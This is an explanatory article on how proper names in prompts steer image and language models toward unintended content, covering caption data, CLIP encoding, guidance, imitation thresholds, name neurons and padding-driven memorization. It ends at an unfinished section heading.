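# How proper names and cultural references steer generative models toward unintended associations

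## How generative models learn what a name refers to

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. A language model continues a piece of text. Both are neural networks, and both learn nearly everything they can do with names from material on the web. Text-to-image models learn from pictures and the text that appeared beside them, while language models learn from running text. A proper name refers to a named entity, meaning a particular person, character, place, brand or work. Training gives the model associations, which are links between a word and the content that occurred with it in the data, rather than a list of named entities. Because of these links, a prompt for Sherlock Holmes eating breakfast may produce a picture with a pipe on the table.

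Much of what researchers know about names in image generators comes from Stable Diffusion, a family of models that first appeared in 2022, because outsiders can inspect both the models and their training data. Newer systems differ in several ways, but the whole process is easiest to see in Stable Diffusion.

### Where the captions come from

Stable Diffusion learned from subsets of LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.85 billion image-text pairs. To build it, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) began by searching Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, for images with alt-text in their HTML. Browsers show this text when an image cannot load, screen readers read it aloud to blind users, and search engines use it to index the page.

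*Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of how image-text datasets are filtered, cites extensive research showing that a large share of websites ignore the accessibility guidelines for alt-text. The sample captions that Schuhmann and colleagues print from their dataset include "Green Apple Chair", "sun snow dog" and "pink, japan, aesthetic image". In the part of their dataset where software could detect no language, the pictures often show products or places, and the text may include search-engine keywords and product tags.

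LAION's builders filtered every image-caption pair with CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text fits an image, and threw out English pairs that scored below 0.28. Together with a similar cut-off for other languages, this removed about 90 percent of some 50 billion candidates. The score compares the whole caption with the whole image, so a picture can pass without containing the person named in the caption. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) compared LAION images with reference pictures of people and art styles. They found that, on average, the named person or style was present in only 60 percent of the images whose captions mentioned it. One example is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, Tom Cruise's mother, whose name appears in the captions of pictures that do not show her.

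Duplicate images skew the links further because each copy counts separately in training. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate of 700 million duplicate images in LAION-5B. The organization behind the dataset has since released a version revised for safety, with about 5.5 billion image-text pairs.

Even an accurate caption leaves open which part of an image a name refers to. A photograph captioned "Sherlock Holmes, Baker Street" might show a man, a hat, a pipe, a front door and a lamp post. Nothing marks the man in the picture or shows which words name the person and which name the place, so this one picture gives a model no reason to link "Holmes" with the face rather than the lamp post. Over thousands of pictures, the link to the lamp post mostly disappears, because lamp posts appear under many other captions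 and are missing from most pictures of Holmes. The hat and pipe stay linked to the name, because training strengthens the association between a name and whatever recurs with it, even if that thing is no part of what the name means.

Developers of recent models have largely stopped relying on alt-text. *Lens* (2026), from a Microsoft team, describes a training set of 800 million images with GPT-4.1 captions that average 109 words. GPT-4.1 was instructed to name well-known landmarks, celebrities, characters and dishes. Alibaba's *Z-Image* (2025) gives its captioning model the information that accompanied each image, which reduces errors in naming public figures and landmarks. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026), an open dataset of 103.8 million images, takes most of them from LAION and a similar collection, COYO, and recaptions them with several models.

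A long caption describes the hat and the pipe in separate words, which in principle should weaken their association with the name. But it also relies on the captioner to identify the person. If the captioner doesn't recognize someone and has no other information about who they are, the caption will read "a man in a grey coat", and the name never enters training. Even with long captions, training still pairs a whole text with a whole image.

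### One prompt, from text to picture

Given the prompt "Sherlock Holmes eating breakfast", an early version of Stable Diffusion first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) describes the resulting sequence as a start marker, the prompt's tokens, an end marker, and padding that fills the sequence up to 77 places. If each of the four words makes one token, padding takes up 71 of the 77 places.

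The tokens then go to the text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors. In these versions, the encoder is the text half of CLIP. A vector that represents a word, a prompt or an image is called an embedding, and embeddings are designed so that similar things lie close together. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP to do this with 400 million image-text pairs from the web, in batches of 32,768. A batch of N pairs has N × N possible matches between a text and an image. Training raised the similarity of the N true matches and lowered it for the N² − N false ones.

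CLIP's developers first tried to train a model to predict the exact words of each caption, but this was slow because many different descriptions and comments can accompany a picture. They switched to the easier task of predicting which text, as a whole, belongs to which image. This made CLIP practical to train, but the task doesn't require the model to identify which part of the image a given word describes.

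CLIP's text encoder also converts all text to lower case, so "Tiger Woods" becomes "tiger woods" and loses the capitals that help a human reader recognize the golfer's name. The encoder can then use only the neighboring words to distinguish the name from the animal and the trees.

Information in the encoder flows forward along the sequence, so the vector for "breakfast" in this prompt reflects "sherlock holmes" and differs from the vector for "breakfast" in a prompt about a child. The end marker comes after all the words, so its vector can summarize the whole prompt. Kim and No point out that CLIP's training directly optimizes only the end marker's vector, even though Stable Diffusion uses all 77 vectors.

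The picture begins as random noise. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design that Stable Diffusion follows. A separate network compresses images into a much smaller grid of numbers, and the generator works on that grid. At each step, the generator estimates the noise in the grid, and the program removes part of that noise. After dozens of steps, the decoding half of the compression network expands the clean grid into a full picture.

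The prompt enters through cross-attention, the step at which the generator reads the prompt's vectors while forming the picture. Each position in the grid produces a query vector, and each of the 77 text vectors produces a key and a value. The operation is

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where Q, K and V stand for the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. In words: compare the query at one position with all 77 keys, turn the results into weights that add up to one, and mix the 77 values in those proportions. A position where a face is forming might put much of its weight on "holmes", and a position near the table might put more on "breakfast". This happens in several layers of the network and again at every denoising step.

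The training objective shows where the pipe comes from. Developers take a training image, add a known amount of noise, and have the network estimate that noise with the caption as a further input. The quantity they minimize is the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

where ε is the true noise, z_t the noisy grid at step t, y the caption, τ the text encoder and ε_θ the network's estimate. The formula has no term for reference. If pipes are common under captions that mention Holmes, then an estimate that leans toward a pipe lowers the average error, exactly as an estimate that leans toward the right face does.

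### Guidance and negative prompts

Left at that, the generator tends to follow prompts loosely. The standard remedy comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they blank out the caption at random for some share of the examples, so that one network learns to estimate noise both with a text and without one. During generation the program makes both estimates at every step and combines them:

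estimate = ε(empty) + s × [ε(prompt) − ε(empty)]

When the scale s is 1, the result is the estimate for the prompt. When s is above 1, the result overshoots that estimate. For example, if the empty prompt gives 0.2 for one number in the grid and the real prompt gives 0.5, setting s to 5 gives 0.2 + 5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 1.7. According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), images then match the prompt better but vary less. The scale multiplies everything that the prompt changes relative to no prompt, so when the prompt contains a name, guidance amplifies the pipe along with the face.

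A negative prompt is text that guidance steers the image away from, using the existing guidance formula. As *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) explains, the standard rule replaces the empty prompt with the unwanted text in both places it appears in the formula. To steer the image away from a pipe, a user enters "pipe" as the negative prompt, and the program subtracts whatever "pipe" contributes.

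A negative prompt can fail to remove an object, or even add it. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, tracked how negative prompts act in Stable Diffusion 2 over 30 denoising steps. The model makes separate estimates for the positive and negative prompts from the same noisy grid and combines them only by subtraction, so the negative prompt has nothing to cancel until the positive prompt has begun to form the object. Its effect peaked around the fifth step for nouns and levelled off around the tenth for adjectives. In one failed case, the attention for an unwanted potted plant reached the plant's corner of the picture only at the eighth step, when the plant was nearly complete, and the plant stayed. Applying "glasses" as a negative prompt during only the first three steps could put glasses into a picture that had none without it. The study used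 only ten prompt pairs, and its test words were common nouns and adjectives, so the step numbers may well not carry over to names or to other models.

Some of this machinery has since changed. *Z-Image* uses a language model as its text encoder and puts text and image tokens into a single sequence, so attention runs among all of them in every layer, without a separate cross-attention step. The fast version of *Lens* needs only four steps and no guidance, so it can't use the usual kind of negative prompt. Both systems also come with a language model that rewrites the user's prompt before generation, so the generator may not receive the words the user typed. *Lens* describes such rewriting as now standard practice.

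### Names in running text

A language model learns from text alone. Developers collect huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, cut it into tokens, and train the network to predict each token from the ones before it. The output is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After "Sherlock Holmes lit his", the probability of "pipe" is presumably high, and after "Katie Holmes lit her" it should be lower, because the prediction depends on all the preceding context. To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. As with images, the training text has no annotations to show that "Holmes" is a detective in one passage and an actress in another, or which of the surrounding sentences are about either of them, so the network can learn only from which words follow which. Image and language models are also less distinct than they were. Aubin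 and colleagues list several recent systems that generate images by predicting tokens too.

### Four outcomes that look alike

A name can affect a model's output in at least four ways, which discussions of the subject often conflate. Verma and colleagues distinguish the first two, verbatim memorization and imitation. In verbatim memorization, the model reproduces a particular training image or passage almost exactly. For example, a prompt with a novelist's name might return her publicity photograph. In imitation, the model generates a recognizable person, character or style in new images. It could show the same novelist riding a camel, even if no one ever photographed her doing so. Imitation requires enough training images of the person (a few hundred, by Verma and colleagues' estimate for three versions of Stable Diffusion), but the model doesn't have to copy any of them.

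When a model has learned nothing about the bearer of a name, it guesses from the name's form. A prompt for the invented name "Ingrid Solbakken" yields a fair-haired woman in a knitted sweater. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) calls this identity fabrication when it involves faces. In its example, image models reproduce the actress's face for "Jodie Foster" but produce a plausible stranger for the invented "Jolie Fuster". Models also make this mistake with things other than people. *Z-Image* gives the example of "squirrel fish", a Chinese dish that a model may depict as a combination of a squirrel and a fish if it has not learned what the dish is.

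Generative models sometimes drift toward related content, adding things associated with a name that the prompt didn't ask for. A model may put a pipe on Sherlock Holmes's table, for example. If the prompt names a novelist and asks for her alone at her desk, the model may add the detective from her books at the window. Drift can even occur without a name, when ordinary words in the prompt lead the model to produce a famous character.

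A single output is often not enough to tell which of these occurred. A perfect likeness may be a copy of a training photograph or a new picture, and a fabricated face looks as convincing as a correct one. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. For instance, removing duplicate images from the training data addresses memorization but doesn't help with a name that the data never contained.

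### What "unintended" means

No prompt specifies every detail of a picture. An image of Sherlock Holmes eating breakfast needs a table, a wall and some light, and adding them is not an error. An association is unintended here when the output contains something specific that the prompt did not ask for, or lacks something that it did ask for. If the image includes a pipe, that is unintended if the user wanted only a man eating eggs, but not if the user typed "Sherlock Holmes" to get the pipe, the hat and the fog without listing them.

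Users often put artists' names in prompts to get a particular style. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (Su, Shechtman and colleagues, 2025) sampled 10,000 prompts by users of the image service Midjourney and found that about a quarter named at least one artist (14.7 percent named one, and 10.8 percent named several). Someone who writes "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" wants the style the model associates with that name, not a portrait of the painter. The same learned association is a problem for a user who includes a name without wanting the style that comes with it.

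Weaker links cause a different failure, in which a name doesn't produce the association the user intended. When Su and colleagues tried artists' names in two more recent open models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, the names often had little or no effect on the style, even in simple prompts. They suspect that the developers had filtered the training data. The models may still be able to produce the style if a user describes it in other words.

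## How many training images a model needs before a name works

Stable Diffusion draws Johnny Depp well after training on roughly 90,000 captioned pictures of him, but it had only three of the singer Samara Joy and draws someone else when given her name. A name starts to produce the right face somewhere between those counts, at a point that Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025) call the imitation threshold in *How Many Images Does It Take?* They put it at 200 to 700 images, depending on the model and the kind of name. Their paper is a revised and retitled version of the 2024 Van Gogh study, and some of the figures changed considerably in revision.

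### An experiment nobody could afford

Take one concept Z, such as one person's face. Let M_k be a model trained on a dataset with exactly k images of Z, and let p be a prompt that mentions Z. The threshold is then

threshold(Z) = min { k : Z is recognizable in M_k(p) }

or, in words, the smallest number of training images at which the model's pictures of Z look like Z.

Measuring the threshold exactly as defined requires training a series of models that differ only in k. For an actor with 100,000 available images, a researcher could train the first model with 50,000 of them, check whether it reproduces the face, and keep halving the range that contains the threshold. This takes about 16 models. Verma and colleagues assumed that training Stable Diffusion once costs $600,000, so finding the threshold for a single actor would cost about $10 million.

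One study compared many people in a single finished model instead of retraining the model with different numbers of images of one person. Suppose the training data contain 300 images of one actor and 5,000 of another. If the two are otherwise alike, the model's images of the first actor show how well it would have drawn the second from only 300. The resulting threshold describes a whole domain, such as celebrities' faces, and can't be read as the threshold for any one celebrity.

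### Counting, generating, comparing

The study covers faces and art styles. It uses 400 celebrities and 400 politicians for faces, and 400 classical and 400 modern artists for styles. The models are Stable Diffusion 1.1, 1.5 and 2.1, plus an earlier latent diffusion model added in the paper's revision.

Verma and colleagues counted the images of a person by searching the captions for the name and downloading up to 100,000 matching pictures, though about a quarter of the links were dead. They kept a picture only if recognition software matched it to one of up to ten reference photographs, which they had checked by hand.

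Next they generated 200 images from each of five prompts, such as "Close-up headshot of X" or "A painting in the style of X", for a total of 1,000 per concept. The imitation score is the average similarity between these images and the ten training images that resemble them most. They used only ten because a comparison with every training image would have lowered the score when the generated images were recognizable but less varied. For example, training photographs of Samuel L. Jackson vary widely in age, hair and beard, but the generated images showed him as a bald, middle-aged man with little or no beard.

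Finally, they sorted the 400 concepts by image count and ran a change-detection algorithm, which finds where the average of a sequence shifts. They took the first shift as the threshold. In the revised version, they repeated this on 1,000 random subsets of the concepts and averaged the results. The table gives the revised thresholds, with the 2024 estimates in brackets.

| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
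|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model | 626 | 449 | 416 | 412 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 399 (364) | 284 (234) | 304 (112) | 208 (198) |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 371 (364) | 302 (234) | 302 (112) | 212 (198) |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 617 (527) | 385 (369) | 330 (185) | 292 (241) |

The 2024 version summarized its results as 200 to 600 images, although its estimates for classical artists went as low as 112. The revision nearly tripled that low estimate for the same two models. The estimates also depend on which names are sampled. For celebrities in Stable Diffusion 1.1, the revised paper gives 399 ± 85 images. The method can't support much more precision than "a few hundred."

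The automatic scores track human judgment. Fifteen participants rated generated images of 40 celebrities for likeness, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the scores. When the researchers converted the ratings to yes-or-no judgments, these matched the threshold results 82.5 percent of the time. For art styles, the researchers relied on a single expert, whose judgments matched the threshold results 95 percent of the time.

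It is less clear why Stable Diffusion 2.1 needs more images than its predecessors. Verma and colleagues suspect its text encoder, because versions 1.1 to 1.5 share a different encoder and have nearly identical thresholds. But those versions also share training data that differ from 2.1's, so the data could be the cause instead.

### Whether the shortcut holds

Comparing different people in one model works only under three assumptions, and the researchers tested each of them.

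One assumption is that people within a domain are interchangeable, so two celebrities with equal image counts should get equal scores. Verma and colleagues took all pairs whose counts differed by fewer than ten images and found average differences close to zero (0.0007 for celebrities, −0.0088 for classical artists). These averages are weaker support than they seem, because a difference of +0.2 in one pair cancels a difference of −0.2 in another. Also, most of the celebrity pairs come from the bottom of the list, where people have almost no images and nearly everyone scores close to zero.

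The researchers also assumed that every image of a person contributes equally to what a model learns. To test this, they further trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on images of five politicians absent from its training data, using 400 images of each drawn from a larger pool. They repeated this 20 times with different draws. Scores averaged between 0.30 and 0.38, with a standard deviation of 0.02 or 0.03. But a random draw of 400 mixes good pictures with bad ones, so the test shows that large samples have similar effects, not that single images do.

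The study's own results count against both assumptions. Celebrities have higher thresholds than politicians in every model. Verma and colleagues think this is because, among people with fewer than 1,000 images, politicians have about twice as many pictures in which they appear alone. The television personality Cacee Cobb has 706 training images, well over the threshold, but she is alone in only six of them, and the model draws her badly.

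The remaining assumption is that no other factor affects both the image count and the likeness. The researchers' test of this assumption came closest to the experiment they could not afford. They picked ten politicians who became prominent after the training data were collected, among them Javier Milei, and continued training Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 50 to 800 images of each. They added random LAION images to bring every training set to 10,000. At 250 images, the average score reached 0.26, the usual level for politicians above the threshold.

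Verma and colleagues call this very close to their estimate of 234 for that model, but the 234 comes from the 2024 version of their paper. The revised estimates for the neighboring model versions, 1.1 and 1.5, are 284 and 302, so the agreement is looser than they say, though still respectable. A bigger worry is that 250 pictures make up 2.5 percent of a 10,000-picture training set but would be only about one in nine million of the roughly two billion pictures in the original training data.

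The same experiment also casts doubt on whether likeness appears suddenly at a threshold. The average scores were 0.07 with 50 images, 0.16 with 100, 0.21 with 200, 0.29 with 400 and 0.34 with 800, so each doubling added between 0.05 and 0.09. The step from 200 to 250 images is a little larger than the steps around it, but the scores don't jump there. A change-detection algorithm describes its data as level stretches separated by jumps, so it can report a jump even where the scores rise gradually. In the 2024 version, Verma and colleagues listed further jumps far beyond the first, for example at 8,571 images for celebrities in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The threshold is therefore better understood as the range in which a face becomes recognizable, with likeness still increasing beyond it.

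The researchers suggest that the threshold could support or undercut claims that a model violates someone's copyright or privacy. But an average over 400 people can't settle one person's case, and even a person's image count can be misleading. The actress Thandiwe Newton has 172 images under that spelling, but the model draws her far better than people with similar counts. She was long credited as Thandie Newton, and that spelling adds 12,177 images. The text encoder gives the two spellings nearly the same embedding (a similarity of 0.96), so what the model learned from one carries over to the other.

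### How a name absorbs its surroundings

The threshold counts only pictures that show the person, but a model trains on every picture captioned with the name. Verma and colleagues found that an average of 60 percent of such pictures show the person, so a name with 1,000 captions comes with about 400 pictures that don't. The model learns to associate the name with whatever recurs in them, as it associates Sherlock Holmes with a pipe. If 200 of them show the same film poster, the poster becomes part of what the model generates for that name.

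The danger is greatest for people known mainly through someone else. An estimated 14 images in the English part of LAION show Mary Lee Pfeiffer, Tom Cruise's mother, far below any threshold in the table. If another ten images captioned with her name showed only her son, the model could link her name to his face almost as easily as to hers, especially since it has already learned to draw his face well from images captioned "Tom Cruise".

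The researchers had a similar problem when they collected reference photographs. They searched for each name on Google Images and used software to pick out the largest group of matching faces. For Miguel Bezos, every face the software selected belonged to his son, Jeff Bezos. The researchers noticed and replaced the pictures by hand, but nobody checks every name this way in a dataset of billions of images.

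Group photographs weaken the link between a name and a face even when the caption is correct. Verma and colleagues suspect that this is why models produce a poor likeness of Cacee Cobb, and group photographs could account for about a fifth of the people whose likeness is poor despite many training images. Other people who appear repeatedly in someone's photographs can also become associated with that person's name.

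Captions also leave out names. In 100,000 random LAION images, face-recognition software found ten very famous people a total of 120 times. If the software matched the faces correctly, the captions left out the person's name in 114 of those cases. Abraham Lincoln accounts for 52 of the appearances and one of the six mentions. Verma and colleagues regard the omissions as negligible because they divide them by all 100,000 images, not by the 120 appearances. The thresholds count only images whose captions include the name. The training data may contain many more images of the person with no text connecting them to the name.

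### Frequency and performance in general

The slow climb in likeness fits a broader pattern. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) examined 4,029 concepts, many of them ordinary nouns such as "goldfish" and "abbey". They counted how often each concept appeared in five image-text datasets, including an image only if its caption contained the word and tagging software found the thing in the picture. They then compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators, all now several generations old.

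Performance followed the logarithm of frequency:

performance ≈ a + b · log(frequency)

Under this formula, going from 100 to 1,000 images improves performance as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, or from 10,000 to 100,000. Frequency still predicted performance when Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million images most similar to the test pictures from a set of 200 million and trained a CLIP model on the rest. Near-copies of the test pictures in the training data therefore don't seem to be the only reason models do well on common concepts.

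This evidence is indirect for names. The main measure for image generators was an automatic score for how attractive a picture looks, and an attractive portrait of the wrong person would score well. The researchers report similar trends for how well images match their prompts, but the prompts come from general test sets that were not designed to check whether a named person has the right face. One of the five datasets, CC-3M, contains no proper names because its makers removed them from the captions.

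Their findings about the datasets apply more easily to people. In every dataset, a few concepts are very common and a large share are rare, and concepts that are rare in one dataset tend to be rare in the others. If the same holds for people, someone who falls below the threshold in one web crawl will probably fall below it in the next, and another crawl of the same kind won't help much.

### When a machine writes the captions

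Every threshold above comes from a model trained on alt-text. Recaptioning, the newer practice of replacing alt-text with machine-written captions, should put the name "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" under fewer pictures of other people, because the new captions are based on what the image shows. But it can also remove the name from pictures that do show her.

In a made-up example, an actor has 1,200 images with correct alt-text, comfortably above the threshold for celebrities. The captioner recognizes him in 5 percent of them and writes "a man in a dark suit" for the rest. If the developers discard the alt-text, only 60 named images remain, too few for the name to work. A superstar with 100,000 images would keep 5,000 at the same rate, and the captioner would presumably recognize a superstar more often. Recaptioning this way would do the most harm to moderately famous people, who have enough images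 at first but not enough to lose most of them.

Whether a captioner leaves out a name depends on its instructions and the information it receives. Microsoft's and Alibaba's teams both took steps to keep names in, as described earlier, so a name missing from their captions would point to a gap in the captioner's knowledge or in the accompanying information rather than a general policy of omitting names.

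Alper and colleagues report that users have found the Flux models from Black Forest Labs worse at drawing celebrities, but the cause is unknown. Some users blame recaptioning, while others think the developers deliberately deleted people's names from the captions. Alper and colleagues cite only GitHub and Reddit discussions for these explanations, so both are speculation. Su and colleagues tentatively attribute the weak effect of artists' names in Flux to filtered training data, but this is also unconfirmed.

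A test across levels of fame might distinguish the two explanations. Ordinary recaptioning should preserve the names of the most famous people, because the captioner recognizes their faces, whereas filtering captions against a list of celebrities should remove exactly those names. The threshold method can't be used on a model like Flux, because it starts by counting images in the training data, which outsiders don't have. Researchers could apply it to a model trained on an open, recaptioned collection such as MONET. Most of MONET's images come from datasets with public alt-text, so they could also count how many names the new captions lost.

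## How a name in the prompt steers the image

Many of a name's associations are already present in the vectors that the text encoder produces, and guidance exaggerates them while the picture forms.

### Several meanings in one vector

"Bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, but CLIP's text encoder produces only one vector for the word. White and Cotterell (2022), in *Schrödinger's Bat*, argue that this vector is roughly a sum of the two senses. They wrote matched prompts such as "a bat in a box", "a vampire bat in a cave" and "a baseball bat in a locker", and used the differences between the vectors for "bat" to estimate a direction for each sense. Then they removed one sense from the vector in an ambiguous prompt, added the other, and passed the result to Stable Diffusion. The images shifted toward the added sense. The same edit worked for other words, including "crane"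 and "seal".

The generator can also draw two things from the average of two prompts' encodings. When White and Cotterell averaged pairs such as "dog" and "lake", both things appeared in 41.5 percent of the images and only one in another 55 percent. They reported only pairs that had already shown the effect, so 41.5 percent is not a general rate. Averaging "cat" and "dog" produced a single hybrid creature instead, perhaps because similar things have overlapping representations.

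A diffusion model can show both senses of an ambiguous word in the same image, whereas a program translating "bat" into French has to choose one, though usually only one sense appears in the image. Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, gave 171 ambiguous words, each as a whole prompt, to 11 image models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. Human raters found more than one sense in about 5 percent of the images (the prompt "bat" sometimes produced Batman). The rate was unrelated to model size, which counts against White and Cotterell's suggestion that larger models show both senses more often because they can represent more meanings.

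These experiments used common nouns, but a shared surname poses the same problem. Information in the encoder flows only forward, so the vector for "holmes" can reflect "katie" in "katie holmes" but not in "holmes, katie". In the second order, only the vectors from "katie" onward can combine the two words.

A name can add things to a picture that nobody asked for without making it look wrong, as when Sherlock Holmes appears with his pipe. An unintended sense of a word is easier to notice. If "bat" produces both a vampire bat and a baseball bat, the picture looks wrong because few training pictures show the two together.

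### Neurons for people and places

In an early study of CLIP's associations, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) recorded which images activated individual neurons, the small units that make up a network. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider", and Spider-Man, whether in costume or in a drawing.

Donald Trump was the only person for whom researchers found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. They labeled about 650 images by hand to see what this neuron responded to. Among the images with the strongest responses (more than 30 standard deviations above zero), over 90 percent were related to Trump. Pictures of people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, produced weaker responses. The training data dated from 2019, and the researchers thought that data from 2016 would probably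 have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron as well.

CLIP has no dedicated neuron for most people and instead represents them through combinations of neurons. The Trump neuron, for example, contributes to the representation of Pence. A less famous person's representation can therefore include neurons for more famous people, which may be another reason a name produces the wrong face.

About 4 percent of the neurons in the main model responded to regions of the world. Such a neuron might respond to a country's name, architecture, clothing, wildlife and public figures, and to faces of its most common ethnicity. The researchers labeled more than 400 images for the neuron that responded most strongly to the word "Ghana". Flags and country names gave the strongest responses, but medium-strength responses were much more common and mostly related to ethnicity. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a shorter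 account of the same work, mentions a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism. Spelling may also create links. One neuron responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, though Goh and colleagues could not rule out coincidence.

All these neurons are in the half of CLIP that processes images, whereas Stable Diffusion uses the half that processes text. The neurons therefore play no part in generating a picture, though the text half probably has similar associations because training aligned the two halves. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) showed that changing such neurons could remove concepts from a model's image captions. This is evidence that they causally affect how a model describes pictures, but the finding doesn't extend to image generation.

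A text encoder processes a prompt in layers, and normally only the last layer's output reaches the image generator. In *Diffusion Lens*, Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024) studied the encoder by generating images from the output of earlier layers instead. They tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a CLIP-type encoder, and DeepFloyd, which uses a language model called T5.

For the names of 30 celebrities, the text encoder's early layers produced a generic human figure, and a recognizable face appeared only in the final layers. When the finished picture of a famous person was wrong, the earlier layers had rarely produced the right face either. The researchers take this to mean that the encoder never had information about the person. Their main results come from DeepFloyd. The picture may develop less gradually in CLIP, because in their animal examples the first meaningful picture from the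 CLIP-type encoder already looked much like the final animal.

Toker and colleagues also found an association overriding an instruction. For the prompt "A black bird and a green bear", the bear came out black at every layer they tried. They suggest that "black bear" is a common phrase in the training data, so the word "black" makes the bear black too. If they are right, the mistake is already in the vectors before the generator draws anything. The phrase "Tiger woods" could go wrong in the same way.

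### Moving a name from one prompt to another

If a name's influence sits in particular vectors, moving those vectors should move the influence. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *MagicNaming* with SDXL, a larger relative of Stable Diffusion that uses two CLIP-type text encoders. They inserted the output vectors from the position of a celebrity's name into the encoding of another prompt, and the celebrity's face appeared in the new scene. Replacing the name's vectors, or moving them to another position, left the rest of the scene intact.

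Zhao and colleagues conclude that a person's identity is separate from the rest of the prompt's meaning. Their direct evidence is a figure with a few examples and no count of how often the swap failed. The figure also doesn't show whether a name adds objects associated with the person. For example, an image that moves Holmes to a beach could get both his face and the beach right but still include his pipe.

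The researchers built a system on this idea. They collected 810,000 images of 42,000 named people and trained a network to predict, from a photograph, the vectors that the person's name would produce. They could then insert predicted vectors for people SDXL had never learned to draw. In a test with 20 such people, the average similarity between faces in different pictures was 0.56, compared with 0.34 when SDXL received the typed name. So a few inserted vectors can keep a face fairly consistent across prompts.

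However, these vectors may contain more than the name. The network learned to predict the first eight vectors of each encoded name, but a short name accounts for only two or three of them. The rest must come from the end marker and padding, which can carry information about the whole text.

Names can also be mixed. *MagicNaming* shows that a point between two name embeddings gives an invented face, which stays consistent from picture to picture. *Inserting Anybody in Diffusion Models via Celeb Basis* (2023) had earlier combined two celebrities' embeddings as

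v = λv₁ + (1 − λ)v₂, with λ between 0 and 1

and went on to represent new people as points in a space formed by celebrity names. Two faces therefore seem to behave like "cat" and "dog", which merged, and unlike "dog" and "lake", which could appear side by side.

### The padding that carries the prompt

Stable Diffusion 1.4 pads a prompt to 77 positions by repeating the end marker. The end marker's vector summarizes the whole prompt, and the encoder turns each repeat into a near-copy of that vector. A prompt of n tokens therefore has 75 − n near-copies of the summary. A four-token prompt has 71, or 72 versions including the original. If all 77 keys matched a query equally well, cross-attention would put 94 percent of its weight on those 72.

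Kim and No tested how much the copies matter, using 458 prompts, such as "Living in the Light with Ann Graham Lotz", that make the model reproduce a training image almost exactly. Each prompt had to reproduce the same image from ten different samples of starting noise. Because the picture hardly varies by chance, any large change must come from the researchers' edit.

Kim and No edited the text encoder's vectors before the generator used them. In some tests they set vectors to zero, and in others they replaced one kind with another. They then compared each new picture with the one from the unedited vectors using SSCD, a score designed to detect copied images. The score is close to 1 for near-identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones, and they treat anything above 0.5 as a copy.

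| Edit to the 77 vectors | Similarity to the original picture |
|---|---|
| Blank the end marker | 0.95 |
| Replace the padding with the end marker's vector | 0.85 |
| Replace the words and the end marker with the average padding vector | 0.50 |
| Replace the words with the end marker's vector | about 0.5 |
| Replace the words and the padding with the end marker's vector | 0.49 |
| Blank the words | 0.42 |
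| Blank the padding | 0.07 |
| Blank the end marker and the padding | 0.04 |

Blanking the end marker barely matters, because dozens of near-copies remain in the padding. Blanking the padding destroys the likeness, even though every word and the real end marker remain. Kim and No also found that swapping only the end markers' vectors between two prompts had no visible effect, but swapping the padding vectors as well changed the picture to match the other prompt.

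The typed words still matter, because replacing "Ann Graham Lotz" with another name changes the summary and therefore all its copies. In the experiment, much of the name's influence reaches the picture through the padding, and less through the vectors at the name's own position.

Kim and No go further and call the influence of the word vectors on memorization minimal, which is a stronger claim than their results support. Blanking the words lowers the similarity to 0.42, below their own threshold for a copy, although the pictures keep most of their structure.

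Blanking most of the 77 places also weakens the whole text signal, because a vector of zeros still takes a share of the cross-attention weight but contributes nothing. Some of the drop to 0.07 could therefore come from the number of blanked vectors rather than from what they contained.

### Two remedies

The first remedy avoids most of that problem. Kim and No padded the prompt with exclamation marks instead of end markers before encoding it. Every position still held an ordinary vector, but the near-copies of the summary were gone, and the similarity fell to 0.14. Blanking the one remaining end marker too lowered it to 0.08.

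The second remedy keeps the usual padding but blanks 70 percent of it, starting next to the end marker. This gave a similarity of 0.10. Blanking all the padding often ruined the picture, so the remedy stops at 70 percent.

Neither remedy requires retraining or a way to detect memorized prompts in advance. On 1,500 ordinary prompts, automatic scores for image quality and the match between text and picture hardly changed. The remedies were less effective on a broader collection of 500 suspected memorized prompts, where the exclamation marks and the blanked end marker together left an average similarity of 0.39. Kim and No consider that collection unreliable because some of its prompts produce degraded or unrelated pictures.

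They did not test whether a celebrity's face stays as recognizable after either remedy, or whether the things associated with a name appear less often. A general score for how well a picture matches its text could miss both changes, so the results don't show that exclamation marks would remove the pipe from Holmes's table.

### Could deduplication explain the difference?

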